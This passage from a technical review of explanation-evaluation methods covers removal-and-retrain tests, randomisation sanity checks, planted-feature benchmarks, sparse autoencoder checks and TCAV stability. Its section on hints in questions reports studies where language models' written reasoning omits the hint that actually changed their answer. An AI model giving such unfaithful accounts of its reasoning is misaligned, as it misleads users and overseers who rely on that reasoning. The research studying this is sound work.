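The two tests can also be compared with each other, because a retrained network should be more accurate with the features a method ranks highest than with those it ranks lowest. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets, but the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. On the other two datasets, the 10% of features they ranked lowest gave higher accuracy than the 10% they ranked highest.

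For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used ready-trained networks and added three methods. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path. They ran KAFT-C together with a test called |RAFT-C|, which removes the features with the largest scores of either sign and then fine-tunes the head. With 40% of the features removed, the accuracies were:

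| Method | ResNet50, top features kept | ResNet50, top features removed | SwinT, top features kept | SwinT, top features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Gradient × input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
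| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |

SmoothGrad ranks last when the top features are kept and first or second when they are removed. A likely reason is that only KAFT-C uses the sign of the scores. The sign of a gradient indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel supports the class. SmoothGrad may therefore identify the important pixels without showing whether they support or oppose the class.

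On SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients did worse than random when the top features were removed. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients may be close to zero along much of the path, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel out. For example, for the function (x1 − x2)², Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), although removing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the path off the line x1 = x2, which may be why the smoothed version did so much better.

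Some distortions remain. Features that the original network never learned to use, or that duplicate others, can still help the retrained network predict, though less so if only the head is retrained. On CIFAR-10 with 90% removed, no method beat random under |RAFT-C|. The evidence that the new tests are right is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect Integrated Gradients to score best, and they count the fact that it did as evidence for the tests. But Integrated Gradients has an advantage because it uses the same baseline for a missing feature as the tests do.

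### What the removed area reveals

Retraining creates another problem, because the network can learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the blank area.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much the shape reveals. They trained a network on the masks alone, black-and-white images that show which pixels an attribution method selected. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered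 image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can achieve. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. If every removed pixel has the same colour, a network can easily reconstruct the mask, so the third term is almost zero and offsets almost none of the second. Information from the mask could also raise the accuracies in KEAR, where higher accuracy makes an explanation look better.

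Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps less conspicuously. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. They then add a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

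When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave rankings of eight methods with almost no correlation (−0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's running time.

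Agreement between the two removal orders is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because the orders test different claims, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. Cai and colleagues object that many attribution methods define a missing feature by a particular baseline, so a test that replaces removed features differently may be biased against those methods.

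Both ROAR and ROAD also tend to give better scores to maps that highlight compact areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, and 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. They then blurred the maps produced by real attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

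The rectangles are stronger evidence than the blurring, because blurring might make a map's ranking more accurate by removing noise, whereas a random rectangle explains nothing. Filling from neighbours may not solve the problem because it can restore isolated pixels but not the middle of a large gap. The bias towards compact areas may also help explain the earlier success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, and found that squaring alone made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Song and colleagues advise reporting how smooth the maps are alongside their scores.

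A generative model can fill gaps more realistically, but it can introduce effects of its own. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, examine six networks that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance video. A diffusion model regenerates each video's features from a description of the people, actions and outcomes that omits some elements. Omitting the elements that lead to an outcome changed the networks' scores far more than omitting the same number of random elements, although both altered the features by about the same amount. But when they also trained the generator to make the versions differ, the score changes depended on the size of the alteration instead of the content removed. The difference between omitting those elements and omitting random ones also vanished when they trained the description encoder without one of its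 objectives.

### Training the model to tolerate gaps

Another approach is to fine-tune the network on inputs with missing parts before the test. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. Because the choice of parts doesn't depend on any explanation, the network cannot learn to infer the class from their shape, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method. The test never removes more of an input than the fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning removed up to 10% of a 1,000-pixel image and an explanation marks 400 pixels, the test removes at most 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and averages the results over many such choices.

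The F-Fidelity paper checked its test by taking a reasonable explanation and replacing growing shares of it with noise, so that the correct ranking runs from least to most noisy. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, it removed the top features and compared each test's ranking with the correct one, on a scale where −1 is perfect and 1 is exactly reversed. Plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both tended to rank noisier maps above cleaner ones. Random partial removal without fine-tuning scored 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On a second image collection, F-Fidelity scored −1.00, but plain removal was almost as good at −0.97.

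Keeping the top features instead gave the correct order in all four tests on both image collections. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping features, but the result did not hold on sensor data from boilers. There, keeping the top features gave scores of 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where 1 is perfect. On film-review sentences, plain removal already gave the correct order, so fine-tuning had nothing to correct. These checks also compare better and worse versions of one explanation, which is easier than comparing different methods.

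F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned copy instead of the explained network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by making the model that people will use tolerate missing words. It fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with some words masked, and accuracy did not fall on any of 16 datasets. Evaluators can then remove words from the model's input without creating a distribution shift. Developers who plan for such tests can use this method, but an auditor who must evaluate a finished model cannot.

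### Keeping the same amount of text

Retraining a large language model for every explanation method would be very expensive, so evaluators have tried gentler removal. In a test by Zhao and Shan, each word has a score s between 0 and 1, and the program keeps the word with probability s. Otherwise it sets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, to zero. If Δ is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change, and Δ₀ is that distance when every word is zeroed, then

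soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀.

A second measure, soft comprehensiveness, removes each word with probability s and reports Δ / Δ₀. High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods with higher average scores keep more words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores then had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, although random scores contain no information about the model.

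Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average matches a target share π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words in the same order of importance. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the curve.

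After this correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, and no method clearly led. On soft comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models. It beat random scores by 0.14 on one model, mostly because of a single dataset, and by only 0.02 on the other. Several established methods scored below random.

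Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the models need that much context to do the task or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The unnatural inputs may also contribute, since a text with half its embeddings set to zero is unlike ordinary text, no matter how fairly the test treats the methods.

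## Testing explanations against randomised models and planted causes

In removal tests, experimenters infer what a network uses from how its output changes when its input is damaged. They can also design tests in which they know part of the right explanation in advance. They can destroy what a network has learned, which should change its explanations, or plant a cause in the data or the question, which the explanations should reveal.

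### Overwriting the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took the first route. Their model randomisation test has four steps:

1. Produce a heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Overwrite the weights of the last layer with random values and produce a heat map for the same image again.
3. Overwrite the layer before it as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
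4. Measure how closely each new heat map resembles the original.

If the maps stay the same, they don't depend on what the network has learned, so they can't help find faults in it. A second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. In the experiments, this network reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A method that gives it the same maps as a properly trained network reveals nothing about the relation between images and labels.

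Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every layer had random values. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People often expect the evidence to lie along an object's outline, so such maps can look plausible without depending on the model.

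For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained recognisable after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they ranked pixels by signed value, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

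This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. If the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 1, 3), gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.9, 3). A randomised network with the gradient (1, 2, −2, −1) gives (0, 0, −1.8, −1). A heat map of absolute values marks the same two pixels both times, because black pixels get zero whatever the gradient is. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attributed the similarity between maps to this multiplication. They found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

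### Why a good explanation may stay the same

An explanation can change little after a model is randomised even when the explanation method is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point to the choice of task as one reason. An image of a handwritten digit, for example, contains nothing but the digit, so an untrained network responds to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network marks the digit too. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore no evidence against the method.

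They therefore built tasks in which the trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. In another, each picture combined a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. They trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. A third task paired two photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the one that determined the label.

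Guided Backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to the model, but on ordinary photographs its maps look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld suggest instead that the modified test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use, since both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in the randomisation test, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the top-ranked patches of photographs and measured the drop in the network's score. The paper identifies two flaws in the randomisation test that could explain this.

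One flaw concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the similarity measures Adebayo and colleagues used. SSIM compares two images patch by patch, and one of its factors depends on the covariance, which is how far the pixels in the two patches vary together. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the index very small, so an explanation method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

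The other flaw is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of inputs to a single neuron with random weights is at least ten times as strong as another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

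Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The model had changed little, so a faithful explanation should have changed little too. A method could do better on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise.

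Binder and colleagues admit that their blurring test is imperfect too, since it also uses unnatural images and depends on how the images are altered. They accept that changing a model's parameters should affect the explanation. But they think the randomisation test can serve only as a pass-or-fail check, and can't rank two methods that both pass.

### Revised tests and the value of passing

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that had helped gradient methods. The scores of gradient methods got worse, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely changed.

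Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures how complex an explanation is before and after full randomisation:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained,

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, a measure of how evenly the values spread over the histogram's bins. Suppose 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If randomisation leads to an even split, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is 1.13. An explanation made of pure noise is as complex before randomisation as after, so it should score about zero.

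This version reversed one of the original conclusions by ranking Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. However, it also has problems, such as ranking random attributions slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP in some settings. No method was best across all datasets and networks.

Hedström and colleagues also assessed the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results under small disturbances and different ones under large disturbances. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average over their 16 settings was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. These improvements are small, and not every difference was statistically significant. Every method they tested passed on the yes-or-no question.

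Passing is at most a necessary condition for a good explanation. A method could compute correct Shapley values and then give each feature its neighbour's value. For the toy model, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would become (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The method would pass because these numbers change whenever the model does, but they wrongly credit the mane with twice as much as the stripes on the flank. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative for its users.

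Developers can also modify a method so that it passes the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes how gradient × input and LRP pass after a small change that makes the classes compete for each pixel and sets some pixels to zero. The change may improve the maps, but passing the test doesn't establish that. Developers still present passing as a merit of new methods, as Møller and colleagues do for their heat maps.

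### Images built from known parts

Testing whether an explanation is correct, and not just whether it responds to changes in the model, requires knowing what the model relies on. The most direct test is to apply the explanation method to a model whose reasoning anyone can read, then compare the explanation with that reasoning. Nauta and colleagues call this a white box check. The toy model used here is one such model. For a deep network, experimenters can instead control the training data and then check that the network learned what they intended.

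Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Each species has a unique combination of parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in background, lighting and viewpoint. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

A program draws the birds, so it can redraw any bird without its beak and leave no grey patch. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training set. If the remaining parts fit three species, the network learns to treat all three as equally correct. A bird without a beak is then an ordinary input, so the test avoids the distribution shift that affects removal tests on photographs.

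The benchmark compares explanations of different kinds by translating them into statements about parts. For a heat map, the importance of the beak is the sum of the attributions within the beak. Several checks follow, among them these:

- Removing each part in turn gives its effect on the class score, and the explanation's importances should correlate with these effects.
- For each species, the designers know which sets of parts are enough to identify it. The explanation should cover at least one such set. If beak, wings and tail suffice and the explanation marks only the beak and tail, it covers two thirds of the set.
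- Explanations for two different species should highlight the parts that are specific to each.

The second check is valid only if the network has learned the task, so it leaves out birds that the network misclassified. If a network responds to the whole picture, a map that highlights the whole picture would be correct. To guard against this trivial solution, the benchmark also reports how many background objects can be removed without lowering the score by 5% or more.

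Hesse and colleagues rightly put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they describe the first check, because it assumes that each part acts independently. In the toy model, removing one feature at a time gives effects of (0, 0, 0.2), which match occlusion perfectly. Integrated Gradients gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which divides the total correctly but has the worst possible correlation with these effects, −1. Redundancy is likely in this dataset too, because it has only 50 species and some of a bird's parts are often enough to identify it. Controlled images avoid unnatural inputs, but they don't determine what an attribution should mean when features can replace one another.

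### Shortcuts that users do not expect

A more practical test is whether explanations reveal a fault in the model. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers added shortcuts to training images, so that they knew the resulting models relied on them.

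Whether an explanation revealed the shortcut depended on what the user knew. Users who know which signal to look for can, if it is visible, give the model an image that contains it and check whether the explanation marks it. Users who don't know will probably look at ordinary images, so the researchers compared explanations of ordinary images from a model with the shortcut and a model without it. If the explanations look alike, they give users no reason to suspect the faulty model. None of the methods tested could conclusively reveal an unknown shortcut. Signals without a clear location, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find, and feature attributions sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that had none.

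The researchers also ran a study with practitioners, randomly assigning them to be told about possible shortcuts or told nothing. They concluded from the whole investigation that explanations can expose a visible shortcut if the practitioner already knows about it. But someone who has already thought of the hospital tag could also test the model directly, by adding the tag to images and watching the output. Explanations were unreliable for faults that nobody had thought of, which are the faults they are most needed for.

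*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partial defence by measuring how well models with a shortcut can be told from models without one using only their explanations, again without knowing the shortcut. By this measure, some explanations contain substantial information about unknown shortcuts, though often in a form that people can't see. The two results are compatible because a program might detect differences between two sets of heat maps that a person would miss. But the program would need models with and without the shortcut to compare, and a practitioner usually has one model and doesn't know whether it has a shortcut.

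### Planted features in sparse autoencoders

Planted answers and random components can also be used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first created artificial activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. They then trained four current types of SAE, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct average number active at once.

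When every feature was equally common, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to a strict limit on how many features can be active for each example.

In real data, some features are far more common than others. When planted features followed such a distribution, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that don't match the planted ones.

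Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In a second, they could turn by at most about 37 degrees from those values. In a third, the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature becomes active, stayed random. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the restricted ones.

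| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between features and their automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a known property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence that training found the features the model uses. These results don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the handicapped versions still trained some of their weights, and a turn of 37 degrees leaves room for learning. The artificial data also assumes that features are independent random directions, which may not be true of a language model.

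### Hints in questions to language models

Language models can explain their answers in words, often by writing out their reasoning before they answer. An experimenter can also plant a cause for these answers by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. The model answers the question with and without the hint. If adding the hint changes the answer to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

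Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always A. Hints towards wrong answers lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

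*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are several generations old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

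Not mentioning the hint counts against an explanation. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, and supports B with three facts from the question, the explanation omits whatever changed the answer, because the model had the same facts when it answered C. In the terms of Nauta and colleagues, the explanation is at least incomplete, and it is also incorrect if it presents the three facts as decisive.

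Critics reply that models sometimes change their answers from one run to the next, so some switches to B would have happened anyway, and the experimenter has to correct for them. A model can also use a simple hint without writing anything down, because following it takes no reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When its researchers made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them, the models almost always did so in writing.

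This reply limits the result but doesn't overturn it. It suggests that written reasoning is more informative about causes that require many steps than about those a model can act on at once, such as a bias towards an expert's opinion or against an applicant's name. A model that mentions the hint has passed a test for only one cause, so the rest of its explanation may still be false.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

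Researchers have also proposed measures that score the faithfulness of any written explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested these measures on explanations whose faithfulness could be controlled. In one example, the question is "Is Paris the capital of France?" One copy of a language model is edited to make Berlin the capital, and another to make London the capital. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

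A good measure, applied to the first copy, should give the Berlin explanation a higher score than the London one. The share of pairs for which it does so is its causal diagnosticity:

D = (number of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (number of pairs).

Guessing scores 0.5. In the main experiments, each edit was a statement in the model's context, which left the parameters unchanged, and the researchers wrote the explanations to fit the edits.

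There were four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. In a counting question, for example, an edit makes a countertop a fruit and a grape a piece of furniture, so the number of fruits stays the same but the reason changes. The measures work as follows:

- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning. The answer should stay the same.
- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts errors. The answer should change if the model really used the reasoning.
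- CC-SHAP uses SHAP values to compare the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.
- Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
- Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. This is close to a hint test.

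The table ranks them by their average over three tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). It leaves out the analogies, where the edits often failed.

| Measure | Facts (Qwen, Gemma) | Counting | Several steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 | 0.54 |
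| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Early Answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual Edits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

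Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, beating chance significantly in five of the eight combinations of task and model, including on analogies, but its best score was only 0.61. No measure beat chance significantly in all eight, and none did so on the multi-step questions. Filler Tokens had the best single result in the table, with Qwen, but with Gemma it scored the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suspect a distribution shift, in which a model may react to the strangeness of truncated or blanked-out text. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

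Ties can explain the scores near zero. Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits give yes-or-no verdicts rather than graded scores, so both explanations in a pair often get the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava turned Filler Tokens into a yes-or-no measure, its score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.82 to 0.008. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that Counterfactual Edits rates unfaithful explanations higher. The random word it inserts probably changed few answers, and neither of the prepared explanations would have mentioned it. The result also doesn't discredit hint tests, which use a cause strong enough to change the answer.

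These results depend on whether the edits worked. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation's text in each pair was more predictable for the edited model. For facts, it was nearly always the explanation meant to be faithful, but for analogies it was the faithful one in fewer than half the pairs. The study's highest score, 0.94 for CC-SHAP with Gemma, is hard to trust because it comes from the analogies. If the analogies were included, CC-SHAP applied to reasoning before the answer would score 0.56, just above Paraphrasing at 0.55.

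On facts, the check itself separated faithful from unfaithful explanations better than any of the measures did. It can't replace them, because it detects only whether a statement agrees with what the model has just read or learned, not whether the model used the statement to reach its answer.

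## Whether concept explanations match what the model uses

A hidden layer can contain information that has no effect on the output. Suppose the toy model gets a fourth activation, which responds to grass, while the formula for the zebra score stays the same. A linear classifier could predict from this activation whether a photograph shows grass, but changing the activation would not change the zebra score.

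The accuracy of the classifier behind a concept activation vector (CAV) is evidence about whether the model detects the concept. The TCAV score is meant to measure whether the model uses the concept to predict a class. It is the share of the class's images for which the class logit rises along the vector. The score can measure use only if the vector represents the concept it is named after. The scores in a concept bottleneck and the features of a sparse autoencoder must also represent the concepts they are named after. Any of these can fail to match its named concept even when nobody tampers with the model or the data.

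### Random examples and unstable scores

A CAV changes with the random examples used to fit it. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) fitted CAVs for "tail" with 50 random seeds and used each to retrieve photographs of cats. The share of cats retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. Their random examples were arrays of random numbers instead of photographs, which may have made the CAVs less stable than usual.

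More random examples make the vector more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables and text. But the concept examples also contribute to the variance. For PatternCAV, the difference between the two groups' average activations, Schnoor and colleagues derived

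Cov(v) = Σ_C/n_C + Σ_N/n_N,

where Σ_C and Σ_N are the covariances of the concept and non-concept activations, and n_C and n_N are the numbers of examples. A thousand extra random photographs shrink the second term. With only 30 striped photographs, the first stays as it was.

The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the vector is accurate. In the earlier example with 100 zebras, when manes were equally common in the striped and random photographs, S was 0 for the 70 zebras that show all three features. With real samples, the mane component of the vector is only close to zero and varies with the photographs drawn. If the component is 0.001, S is positive for all 100 zebras and the TCAV score is 1, but if it is −0.001, S is negative for those 70 zebras and the score is 0.3. More random examples bring the component closer to zero without making either sign more likely. In most of Wenkmann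 and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed about the same as N grew.

They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which in the toy model would approach 0.65. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that smaller samples make each run's vector noisier. They fit one vector to all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

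α-TCAV = average over x of Φ(α·S(x)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at S = 0. α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 4, each of the 70 borderline zebras counts as about ½ and each of the others as 0.99, so the score is 0.65 whether the small component is positive or negative. This removes the instability, but a reader could still mistake 0.65 for a mild effect on every zebra.

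### Vectors that represent something else

A stable vector may still give a different result in another layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this on Elements, a dataset of generated images of coloured and textured shapes in which they chose the properties that define each class. Linear classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. They proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a part that repeats exactly along the concept's direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

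They also measured how consistent the direction of a concept's influence on a class is across layers, with a score of 1 when all layers give the same direction and 0 when they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the concept-class combinations on Elements and 14% of those for the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six give one direction and two give the other.

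Correlated concepts cause another problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the second network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But since red implied a triangle in the training data, the network might have raised the class's logit slightly for red, even if it didn't need to do so to classify any image correctly.

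Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a classifier can detect a concept from correlations alone. For example, they trained a classifier to recognise images with horses, collected 50 images without a horse that it mistook for horse images, and used these as the positive examples for a second classifier. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of classifier had vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Some similarity is expected because the first classifier's mistakes were used to train the second. The accuracy is stronger evidence that a classifier can detect a concept fairly well from correlations, since the second classifiers were trained without any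 images of the concept.

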